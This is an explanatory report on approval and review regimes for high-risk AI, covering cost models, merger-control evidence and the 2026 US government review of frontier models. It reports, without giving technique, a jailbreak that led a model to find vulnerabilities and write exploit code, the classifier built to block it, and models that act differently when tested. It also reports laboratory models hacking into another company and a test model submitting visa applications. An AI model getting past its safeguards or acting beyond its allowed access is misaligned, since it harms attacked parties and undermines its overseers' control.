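# Review boards and approval requirements for high-risk AI systems

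## What an approval body does and how its effects are measured

An approval requirement for an artificial intelligence (AI) system means that a review body outside the project must agree before anyone may release or use the system. The review body may be a state regulator, a private certifier, a city council or a safety board inside the company that built the system. Governments have long required such approval for medicines, aircraft and nuclear plants, but these requirements are still uncommon for AI. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information about 24 countries and found relatively stable arrangements for controlling deployment in fewer than 30% of them.

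Requiring a second party's approval before release may delay, change or block harmful AI systems. It may spread control over AI, because whoever can refuse approval shares in the decision, or concentrate it, because some developers can afford a review more easily than others. Whatever its outcome, a review also takes staff time, incurs fees and leads to some lost use of the system.

### Approval, advice and notification

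Rules that require nearly identical paperwork can differ completely in force, depending on whether a system may lawfully go ahead after the reviewer rejects it.

A reviewer holds approval power if a project may not go ahead once the reviewer has refused it. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) uses a narrower term, approval regulation, for regimes that combine this veto with compulsory testing, on the model of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A city council that can vote down a camera system also has approval power, whether or not anyone tested the cameras. Under a ratification requirement, one party makes a decision that has no effect until a second party confirms it. The second party's refusal is equally final, but it tends to see only one finished proposal, after the first party has already spent money and staked its reputation on it.

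A decision-maker can ignore the conclusions of an advisory review or an audit. Saparning (2026) writes in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, a proposal for machine-readable deployment certificates, that audits "produce reports, not licenses". Under a notification rule, the developer tells an authority what it is about to do, sometimes waits a fixed time, and can then go ahead without anyone's approval.

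Canada's federal government has combined advice and approval in a single rule. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (April 2023 version) sorts the systems that departments use for administrative decisions into four levels of impact. From level II upwards, qualified experts must review the system, and the department must publish their review or a summary before launch. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department replies with the changes it will make or its reasons for rejecting the recommendations. The rules allow it to launch a level II system even if every reviewer objects. Level III systems also need approval from the department's own deputy head, and level IV systems need approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers.

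The legal test can also understate a reviewer's power. The US executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), provides for a voluntary scheme in which developers of certain frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) give the government up to 30 days' access before wider release. The order does not authorise officials to make the scheme a mandatory licence, so a developer may lawfully release a model that officials dislike. But the government is a significant customer for many of these companies, according to *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, a note by the law firm Fenwick. A permission that firms cannot safely do without is a de facto licence even if no law requires it, and it can be detected only by observing how firms behave.

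One kind of rule can also develop into another. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) sketches a path on which companies first notify the government of a planned frontier training run, later submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, and perhaps eventually wait for a regulator's approval. A developer might write much the same document in the second and third stages, but a regulator's refusal would block the run only in the third.

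### The choices inside an approval rule

Two bodies with the same veto can have very different effects, depending on details that recur in almost every approval rule.

The scope trigger decides which systems must go to review. Canada uses a questionnaire that the department fills in about its own system, while the US order uses a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. Carpenter and Ezell consider scope a particular weakness for AI. A molecule stays the same, but a later user can change a model's risks by retraining it slightly or embedding it in new software, without making anything that clearly counts as a new product. Firms can also arrange their activities to avoid triggering review. HSF Kramer's *When is a transaction that avoids HSR a transaction for avoidance* (2026) describes such a dispute over US merger notification. Instead of buying the chip designer Groq, Nvidia took a nonexclusive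 licence to its technology and agreed to hire its key employees, apparently without filing a notice. Two senators suggested in March 2026 that the deal may have been a way to avoid filing.

The cost of a review depends largely on the evidence the approval body requires. According to Carpenter and Ezell, the main expense of gatekeeping is the experiments that come before the decision. The evidence also limits which problems a reviewer can find. Canadian peer reviewers assess documents without necessarily reproducing a system's results. Even direct testing can miss problems in AI systems, since training may teach a model to behave well in tests and differently in use.

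The effect of a review deadline depends on what happens when the reviewer misses it. If a missed deadline counts as approval, developers in effect only have to notify an understaffed body before they proceed. If the system must wait for a decision, understaffing can block it even though nobody decided to ban it. Canada's directive sets no time limit for the Treasury Board's approval, so a level IV system must wait until the board approves it.

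A reviewer's independence depends on who picks and pays them. Canadian departments choose their own peer reviewers and must vet them for conflicts of interest, such as earlier work on the system or payment for the review. The government also cautions departments against reviewing each other's work. An appeal lets a developer contest a refusal, and *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) cites such procedural safeguards as one reason to think an approval regime would survive a constitutional challenge in the United States. Appeals correct only mistaken refusals unless outsiders can also challenge approvals.

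The power to recall a system after release affects how strict the first decision needs to be. Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2024), in *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, model a trade-off in which a regulator learns more about an activity once it is under way, but undoing it then is costly. Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani (2018), in *Regulation with Experimentation*, use a running estimate of the probability that a product is good. Ideally, testing continues while the estimate lies between two cutoffs. The product goes on the market if the estimate reaches the upper cutoff, and the developer gives up if it falls to the lower one. Evidence keeps arriving after release, and the product comes off the market if the estimate falls to a third cutoff. They find that when a good product brings society large benefits that its maker cannot capture, the regulator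 should set both the approval and withdrawal standards below the ideal, because strict standards would discourage firms from testing such products at all.

That approach depends on withdrawal working. A company can switch off a service it hosts, but it cannot recall a model whose parameters others have downloaded. Follow-up after approval can be weak even in a mature regime. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later firms had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to further studies.

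### A cost model with invented numbers

Whether a review is worth its delay depends on how long it takes, what the system would earn in that time, how likely and how large the harm is, and how often the review catches harmful systems. In a hypothetical example, a system earns its owner 1 million a day and has a 2% chance of causing 1 billion in harm, net of what the harmful system would have earned. A review that takes 30 days and catches half of harmful systems saves an expected 10 million (half of 2% of 1 billion) but costs 30 million in delay. It would be worth the delay only if the chance of harm exceeded 6%. If the review took 10 days and caught the same share, the delay would cost 10 million and the review would break even at a 2% risk.

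This assumes that the shorter review catches as many harmful systems as the longer one. If it caught only one in six, its break-even would return to 6%.

Reviewers also turn down systems that would have done no harm. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) sets out the standard form of this screening problem, which comes from the economists Sah and Stiglitz. Proposals are good or bad, the organisation cannot see which, and it pays one price for accepting a bad proposal and another for rejecting a good one. In AI review these mistakes are false approval and false refusal. Write *p* for the chance of harm, *c* for the share of harmful systems that the review catches, *H* for the harm, *D* for the cost of delay, *f* for the share of safe systems it refuses and *V* for what each of those would have earned afterwards. The review pays when

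$$p\,c\,H > D + (1-p)\,f\,V$$

which puts the break-even risk at

$$p^* = \frac{D + fV}{cH + fV}$$

Suppose a safe system would have earned for another 300 days after the review, so that each false refusal costs 300 million. The break-even risks are then:

| | No false refusals | 1% of safe systems refused | 5% of safe systems refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-day review | 2.0% | 2.6% | 4.9% |
| 30-day review | 6.0% | 6.6% | 8.7% |

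If the quick review refuses about 7% of safe systems, it does no better than a 30-day review that refuses none. Adding reviewers who must all agree makes false approvals rarer and false refusals more common.

Different assumptions could change these figures substantially. Lost earnings only roughly measure lost benefit, because users may gain more from a system than they pay for it, or may lose very little if a rival's product serves them in the meantime. A 30-day delay costs 30 days of earnings only if the system's commercial life ends on a fixed date, for instance when a successor replaces it. Otherwise, most of the money arrives later. If a recall could stop the harm halfway, prior review would prevent less harm, and the break-evens without false refusals would double to 4% and 12%. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), a welfare model for AI systems whose parameters anyone can download,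 also counts a fixed loss for each year of delay, but it subtracts the harm that accumulates before release too, so it does not assume that waiting is safe.

The size of the harm is the largest uncertainty. If it rises from 1 billion to 10 billion, the 30-day review breaks even at 0.6%. For frontier AI, Carpenter and Ezell leave open whether anyone can assign usable probabilities to such harms. The model is therefore better for comparing two review designs than for deciding whether to require a review.

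A neutral rule can concentrate control through the cost of testing. Developers lose money from delay in proportion to their earnings, but a testing bill may be the same for everyone. A bill of 5 million equals five days' earnings for a system that earns 1 million a day and fifty days' earnings for one that earns 100,000 a day.

### Why refusal rates mislead

A review body's refusal rate can be a misleading measure of its strictness, because applicants choose what to submit. A body that refuses 1% of applications may be stricter than one that refuses 30%. *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) uses a model of drug approval to show that a regulator can deter firms from submitting the worst products while still approving some that fall just short of its standard.

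Merger control has better evidence on deterrence than AI does. In a 2017 note, *The deterrent effect of competition authorities' work*, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) argued that if a regime blocked every harmful merger, nobody would propose one, and the regime's measured direct benefit would be zero. Surveys that the CMA cites suggest that firms abandon between 4% and 18% of mergers because they expect the authorities to object, and restructure a further 2% to 15%. A VoxEU column reports a 2007 survey of legal professionals in which firms abandoned or altered about five mergers for every one that the UK authorities blocked or modified, and treats that ratio as a lower bound. The CMA is more cautious about the survey evidence because it is old and self-reported and does not measure the harm avoided.

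Applicants also change their proposals during review. According to *Online Appendix to “Stealth Consolidation”* (Wollmann, 2018), the United States blocks few mergers because the parties to most challenged deals restructure them. Likewise, if an AI developer dropped a feature or restricted access to get its system approved, the statistics would show only an ordinary approval.

The evidence on approval bodies' mistakes is also uneven. Carpenter and Ting recount an FDA epidemiologist's estimate that the approved arthritis drug Vioxx caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths, and a critic's estimate that the late arrival of a heart drug caused more than 10,000 American deaths a year. The critic did not use a rigorous statistical method, and Carpenter and Ting knew of no attempt to replicate the estimate. Neither estimate includes the deaths that the FDA prevented by keeping other drugs off the market.

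A review can also deter activity that isn't harmful. The CMA's *Wider Benefits of Competition Policy and Enforcement* (2023) reports evidence that merger control deters some beneficial deals, for example when companies overestimate the chance of a prohibition, though it describes the effect as relatively small. The AI equivalent is a developer with a safe system who never applies for approval. Society loses the system's benefits, as it would if the reviewer had wrongly refused it, but the reviewer's records contain no refusal.

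### Evidence that does better

The number of refusals doesn't show what developers would have released without the review. A change in the rule that decides which cases need review can provide an estimate. In December 2000, the United States raised the threshold for notifying the authorities of a merger from 15 million to 50 million dollars. In *Stealth Consolidation*, Wollmann (2019) studied the newly exempt deals. Antitrust investigations of them fell almost to zero (from around 150 a year, by the CMA's account). Mergers between competitors rose sharply, which a count of blocked mergers would not have shown, and effectively all of the rise came from firms responding to lighter scrutiny.

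While that study measured behaviour, Wollmann's *How to Get Away with Merger* examined the harm from mergers between dialysis providers. Exempt mergers almost completely escaped enforcement. They increased concentration and worsened the quality of care, as measured by hospitalisation and death rates. This is much closer to the evidence we would want for AI, which would show what happened to people when comparable cases went through without review.

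Researchers could use the same design wherever an AI threshold moves, or where one jurisdiction adopts a rule before a similar neighbour does. They would have to watch for firms that position themselves around the threshold. The CMA describes a study which found that a disproportionate number of acquisitions meant to shut down the target's research fell just below the notification threshold. Such clustering is a sign that firms want to avoid review, but it makes a simple comparison of cases just above and just below the threshold unreliable.

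The effect of review is harder to measure when the harm is rare. In the invented example, a hundred systems with a 2% risk each would produce two disasters on average without review and one with it. But a hundred unreviewed systems would have one disaster or none about 40% of the time by chance, so even a hundred cases would provide little evidence of whether review worked. For frontier models, a hundred comparable cases may take years to accumulate.

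Review bodies could get quicker evidence from their own procedures. If they recorded each system as its developer first submitted it and again as released, outsiders could see what the review had changed. Logs of withdrawn applications would show some of the effects that refusal counts miss. The most direct test would be to mix systems with known faults and systems known to be sound into the applications, without telling reviewers which are which. The results would provide estimates of *c* and *f*, the two terms in the cost model that depend on the reviewers' skill.

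## The US government's review of frontier models in 2026

In June 2026, US officials kept Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models from the general public while examining them. No statute requires AI developers to get approval before releasing a model. Officials have not published their tests or the standard they applied, so most of what outsiders know comes from the two companies and journalists' unnamed sources.

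### From a voluntary order to an export ban

In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in software and combine them into working attacks without human help. The company considered it too dangerous for general release. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave Mythos to 12 US technology and financial firms so they could repair their own systems, and then to about 40 other software companies.

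The White House then drafted an executive order. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* describes a draft under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to frontier models up to 90 days before wider release. President Donald Trump called off the signing on May 21, hours before it was due. According to CyberScoop, he told reporters that he disliked certain aspects of the order and worried about competition with China. He also called it a "blocker", but Tech Policy Press pointed out that the leaked draft did not require anyone to submit a model.

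On June 2 the president signed a revised version, Executive Order 14409, which shortened the 90-day period to 30 days. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which systems meet the classified threshold for "covered frontier models", and officials help developers choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to them. The text in the Federal Register sets no standard that a model must pass and provides for no verdict when the 30 days end. Fortune (2026) reported that the White House insisted it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models".

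The order's bar on mandatory licensing covers only the section on frontier models. A later section preserves the powers other laws give government departments, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days after the signing.

Anthropic had released two versions of a newer model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public and had safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to the company said that Anthropic had notified the government several times and that the government did not object.

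On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The next day Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. US export rules can treat the release of technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country, so the directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and it switched both models off for everyone that night.

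Two weeks later, on June 26, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of organisations he had approved. He left Fable 5 blocked and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported. The government lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 came back the next day.

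OpenAI had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began with a limited preview on June 26. The preview went to around 20 organisations that the government had approved, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*. The administration cleared a broad launch on July 8, and OpenAI released the model the next day.

| Model | Restricted from | Customers with access in the meantime | Restriction ended |
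|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 12 | None | July 1, after about 18 days |
| Claude Mythos 5 | June 12 | None until June 26, then an approved list | Controls lifted June 30, with access still limited to partners |
| GPT-5.6 | June 26 | About 20 organisations | July 9, after 13 days |

### What Amazon found and what Anthropic changed

How much harm the suspension could have prevented depends on what the jailbreak let people do. The fullest description comes from Anthropic, which had a large commercial interest in playing it down. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that Amazon's prompts got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

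Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could write the exploit code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older Anthropic model. If these results are right, switching off Fable 5 denied attackers very little, because they could get the same help from models still on sale.

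Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with it. She thought the researchers had asked questions that people defending a system would normally ask. She is not a party to the dispute, though Anthropic showed her the report. GeekWire also mentions other independent experts who doubted that the finding was severe.

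Anthropic's comparison shows that the particular outputs in Amazon's report were unremarkable, but someone might have extended the same technique to unlock capabilities that only a Mythos-class model has. Anthropic says no jailbreak reported to it had done that. Officials seem to have focused on the power of the model behind the safeguards. One told Axios that rival models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. On this view, the same small weakness in the safeguards is more worrying in Fable 5 than in GPT-5.5. A useful test would have given skilled attackers the technique and a few days, then measured how much further they got with Fable 5 than with a weaker model. Neither side describes such a test in its account of June.

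The repair was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors a conversation and blocks requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests too, as a safety margin, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the line still produces nothing dangerous. It believes Amazon's technique got only into this margin, but it still worked with the government on a classifier aimed at the technique, and reports that the new version blocks it in over 99% of cases.

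That figure covers one known technique, so it is weak evidence about techniques nobody has found yet or attackers who reword their prompts after each refusal. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no rate for these false alarms, so it is impossible to tell whether the change was worthwhile overall. Each false alarm does limited harm because Fable 5 passes the blocked request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and the user gets a weaker answer instead of none.

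Anthropic is the only public source for the government's technical view. The company says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models, examined the safeguards Fable 5 had when the Commerce Secretary acted against it, as well as the new ones, and agree that both are "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic reports their view correctly, the review improved safeguards that the department's own testers already rated highly, which suggests a modest gain. The researchers could still think the old safeguards were too weak for such a capable model.

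The changes in procedure may outlast the classifier. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It also began drafting a severity scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposed scale has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond tools that are already available
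- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily others can find it

By Anthropic's account, Amazon's finding would score low on the first of these. With the scale, the two sides could at least have argued about the same thing on June 12. The scale's drafters include companies whose own models it would be used to grade, so officials would have reason to check the scores themselves.

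### The security case for speed

The administration gives a different account of that Friday. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that the administration acted reluctantly after he refused. Other officials called the controls a last resort after hours of talks. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports both accounts. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident, and that the government would not have issued the order if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

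Anthropic's side says it got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take the models down and no details of the threat. In both versions, the talks took place and Anthropic did not pull the model. The versions differ on whether officials had told the company enough to justify doing so.

Amazon has said little publicly except that governments often seek its advice on security risks. Sources familiar with the company told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy had stressed his concern about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other laboratories. The directive applied to only one. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors, with at least $13 billion in the company, so it had no obvious financial reason to exaggerate the problem.

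Officials had worries besides the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan, drawing partly on the *Washington Post*, describe a dispute over who could use Mythos. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 trusted organisations, which the administration approved, and later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of ties to China. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The news site Semafor reported, citing unnamed sources, that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak. Semafor could not establish what evidence supported the suspicion, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it.

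These suspicions are the best argument for acting within a day. Anthropic could switch its models back on later, but nobody can undo a successful attack on a bank or a power grid. If a hostile group already had the technique, each day of notice would have given it another day to use it. Officials may also have had intelligence they could not share with the company. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank that is otherwise very critical of the episode, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

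The argument is strongest for the first few days, when officials knew least. By Sunday, June 14, Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington to meet them, but Fable 5 stayed offline for another two weeks. Those two weeks can be justified only by the test results, which officials have not disclosed.

That day, Anthropic objected that one narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for a recall. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it argued that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so applying the same standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases. This is a good objection to a rule for all models, but a weaker one to a rule limited to models above a very high capability threshold, which is how officials described their policy to Axios. Even the narrower rule could still block every new frontier model.

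### The costs

Fable 5 was on sale for three days and then offline for about 18. Anthropic described it as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people", which probably counts everyone who could have used it. Most of them could switch to other Anthropic models, which the directive did not cover. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and users had lost access by about 10 p.m., so businesses that relied on the model in their work had no time to prepare.

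The suspension also interrupted security work, because partners who were using Mythos 5 to find and repair flaws in their own software lost access to it for at least two weeks. Overseas partners waited longer, because the approved list of June 26 contained only US organisations. If attackers were making progress with other tools in that time, the suspension could have increased the risk of some attacks while reducing the risk of others. Nobody has published figures that would allow a comparison.

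The main drawback of the review for GPT-5.6 was 13 days of restricted access. OpenAI has not said that the government asked for any change to the model, and it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version, as below its "Critical" threshold for cyber risk. The delay may still have been useful as a trial run. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it would use the preview to check whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work, and it gave uncertainty about the model's capabilities as one reason for a phased release. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote elsewhere that the preview replaced an open launch. Both statements can be true, but they make it hard to tell how much of the caution came from the government.

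The review also has continuing costs. Anthropic promised technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, dedicated research teams and a "significant" share of its computing power for government testing. A company valued at $965 billion can afford this, but a much smaller developer with a model over the threshold would find it harder, and it is unclear whether officials would expect the same commitments from it.

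### A licence without a licensing law

The legal basis for the June 12 directive is uncertain. The government had never before extended export controls to AI models or to providing access to them, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department tell one company in confidence that it now needs a licence. One difficulty, according to the Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is that the regulation he cited concerns military intelligence uses in a defined set of countries, including Russia and China, but he applied it to foreign nationals of every country.

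The harder question is whether using a model counts as an export. A user of Fable 5 sends a prompt and receives an answer, but never obtains the model's parameters, architecture or code. The Commerce Department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules, and it explained in 2016 that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. The department could reply that a rival can distill a model by asking it an enormous number of questions and training a copy on the answers. The essay compares this with compiled software, which the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exclude even though people can laboriously reconstruct its source code.

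A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the directive in court on June 23. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review before the letter and that the law did not require one.

A directive with doubtful legal authority can still be effective, because a court might take months to strike it down and a frontier model may have a successor by then. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the letter had created "a de-facto licensing regime" because companies would not want to cross the White House. An administration official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the government, which is hard to reconcile with a voluntary scheme.

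OpenAI's behaviour is the best evidence for the claim. Two weeks after Anthropic's models went offline, OpenAI gave up a planned open launch because officials asked it to. Altman told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, but said in its announcement that this sort of process should not become the long-term default (Fortune, 2026). It may have cooperated partly to gain a say in the permanent rules, which it was then helping to develop. Even so, OpenAI acted as if it needed permission, since it accepted a restriction it had publicly called bad news.

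The libertarian Cato Institute and the Center for American Progress usually disagree about regulation, but both conclude that the process is a licence in practice. Cato's *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) argues that the process may be worse than an FDA for AI, which Londoño also opposes. The FDA has to decide on technical grounds, through an established procedure and under congressional oversight, whereas in June companies had no public standard to meet and nowhere to appeal. Anthropic got its models back on sale through private negotiation, and outsiders still do not know why the models were judged too dangerous to sell and then safe enough.

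The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns mainly of favouritism. In its hypothetical examples, the administration could secretly make one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which the president's family had invested. It also cites the Pentagon's existing dispute with Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a "supply chain risk" earlier in the year after the company refused contract terms that would have allowed its models to control autonomous weapons or carry out mass domestic surveillance.

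Sacks denies that this dispute played any part. OpenAI's treatment gives him some support, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration and also had to wait. Its treatment was milder, with a request instead of a directive and a preview instead of a shutdown. But the circumstances also differed, because GPT-5.6 had not yet launched and no one had taken a jailbreak of it to the Treasury Secretary. Comparing the two cases therefore cannot show whether politics affected the outcome.

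The critics and the affected company want similar remedies. Anthropic said on June 12 that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent process set by law. The Center for American Progress would give the president temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. Londoño wants Congress to write the standards and limits. Several bills would replace the current process.

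### Approved customers first

Each restriction limited a powerful model to a short list of users. Mythos 5 became available again on June 26 to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). GPT-5.6 went to about 20 organisations, which OpenAI did not name. During those weeks, the approved organisations could use tools that others could not buy to find flaws in software, including their competitors'.

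Anthropic had already limited the first Mythos to 12 partners in April on its own initiative, and Bove observes that the June list resembled the company's earlier strategy. Some concentration of access is hard to avoid if defenders are to get a head start on attackers. Anthropic had drawn up its own lists and consulted officials about them, but after June 12 a cabinet secretary decided which organisations were on the list and could remove any of them without giving a public reason.

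The review spread control in one sense, since a company could no longer decide alone. But the second decision-maker was a small group in the executive branch that acted without a court or legislature, and every company had to deal with the same group.

Foreign governments took the shutdown as a warning about their dependence on US AI. Nolan quotes politicians in France and Britain who wanted more domestic AI capacity because a US decision had cut off their hospitals, companies and researchers overnight. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity or the internet, as infrastructure that its foreign owners can shut off. If other states respond by building their own frontier models, US review could eventually make control over AI less concentrated, but more models would be outside the reach of that review.

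### The unpublished framework and GPT-6 Astra

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* reported that on August 3 the White House said they had met the deadline, but it would not disclose the framework's contents. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold for coverage, but not the framework. An official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

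The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and some smaller firms, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Companies at the meeting could find out what officials expected, but developers outside the group and customers whose access depends on the list of trusted partners could not.

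The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on September 1 to enforce a freedom of information request for the framework, its legal authority and the names of the participating companies. It also asked for a preliminary injunction (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models the framework covers. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent assessments.

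OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, after submitting it to the government for review. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called this the company's "standard testing process" and declined to explain how it worked. OpenAI had also delayed Astra to add safeguards. Neither the length of that delay nor the length of the review was disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell how much the review delayed the release.

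Astra is the first OpenAI model to reach the company's Critical threshold for cyber risk, which GPT-5.6 had not reached. Yet the government did not impose a preview like the one in June, probably because the review had moved to before the launch announcement, when it disrupts customers less and is harder for the public to see. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of business customers, partly because it was short of computing capacity, and promised general access within days. The public version refuses advanced cybersecurity tasks.

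Google said in July that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. The release of a later model, such as Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2, does not by itself show whether officials tested it first or for how long, because the threshold for review is classified and submission is voluntary.

### Use inside the laboratories

A model can do harm before its release. In July, OpenAI's models hacked into another company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later confirmed that its own models had done the same kind of thing three times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the Hugging Face incident exposed weaknesses in how the company controlled its training and evaluations. A review timed to a product launch would have come too late to prevent the incident.

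In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to use their most advanced AI systems internally first, for instance to speed up AI research. The June order barely covers this internal use. Developers may ask officials whether a model under development counts as covered, but the period of government access is tied to a planned release, so it never begins for a model that a company keeps for its own use. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026), the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, calls for safeguards that cover risky internal uses of advanced models as well as public releases. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) found similar gaps in the US and EU rules of 2025, including definitions so unclear that internal systems may fall outside them.

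Strict release rules could make this worse. If a company has to wait for approval to sell a model but can use it internally straight away, each extra week of review is another week in which only its staff benefit from the model. The company might readily accept the delay if the model is good at AI research.

The export directive did restrict the use of models inside one laboratory, more or less by accident. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Lutnick had to exempt them when he restored Mythos 5. But the restriction depended on an employee's citizenship, not on how risky the work was.

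For now, companies largely set the rules for internal use. OpenAI says it added tests that Astra-based models must pass before internal use, an initial period of restricted deployment, and monitoring that can alert staff to stop a task. It paused work that did not comply. OpenAI designed these constraints and can change them.

The government has started asking for more information about this stage. In September, Trump and AI executives signed an accord that he has called "morally binding". On October 15, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, held its first official meeting. This started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle the technology. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force will build a system for laboratories to give early warning of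 breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Its first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The early warnings would notify the government without giving it power to stop anything, and the meeting did not discuss new laws or rules.

In early December, the *New York Times* reported that the NSA had directly asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research after both companies found weaknesses in encryption that protects the internet. The request concerned internal research rather than a product launch. In a joint statement on December 5, the companies said they had restricted access to the findings but did not announce a pause.

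## Proposals for a permanent AI review body in the United States

Several proposals from 2026 would create a permanent process to replace the improvised one used to take Fable 5 off the market. Their sponsors disagree about whether an official should be able to stop a release, and whether that should happen before or after customers have the model.

### Testing before release

Senator Josh Hawley introduced an early bill for compulsory testing in September 2025. According to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the bill would give the Energy Department 90 days from enactment to set up a programme that tests the most powerful systems for dangerous behaviour. Developers that did not comply would pay at least $1 million a day.

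Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026 would make the NSA the review body. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026), developers would have to register frontier models and hand over their weights (the numbers that training produces) at least 21 days before release. Fines would start at $100,000 for each day a model stays available in breach of these duties, and a large laboratory could easily afford the minimum.

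Warner's bill defines its scope by capability. The text published by the U.S. Senate (2026) covers models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to national security, economic security, or public health or safety, and models that "could be modified" to do so. That wording includes models whose safeguards someone could remove, but almost any strong general-purpose model might also qualify, so the bill's reach would depend heavily on how officials interpret it.

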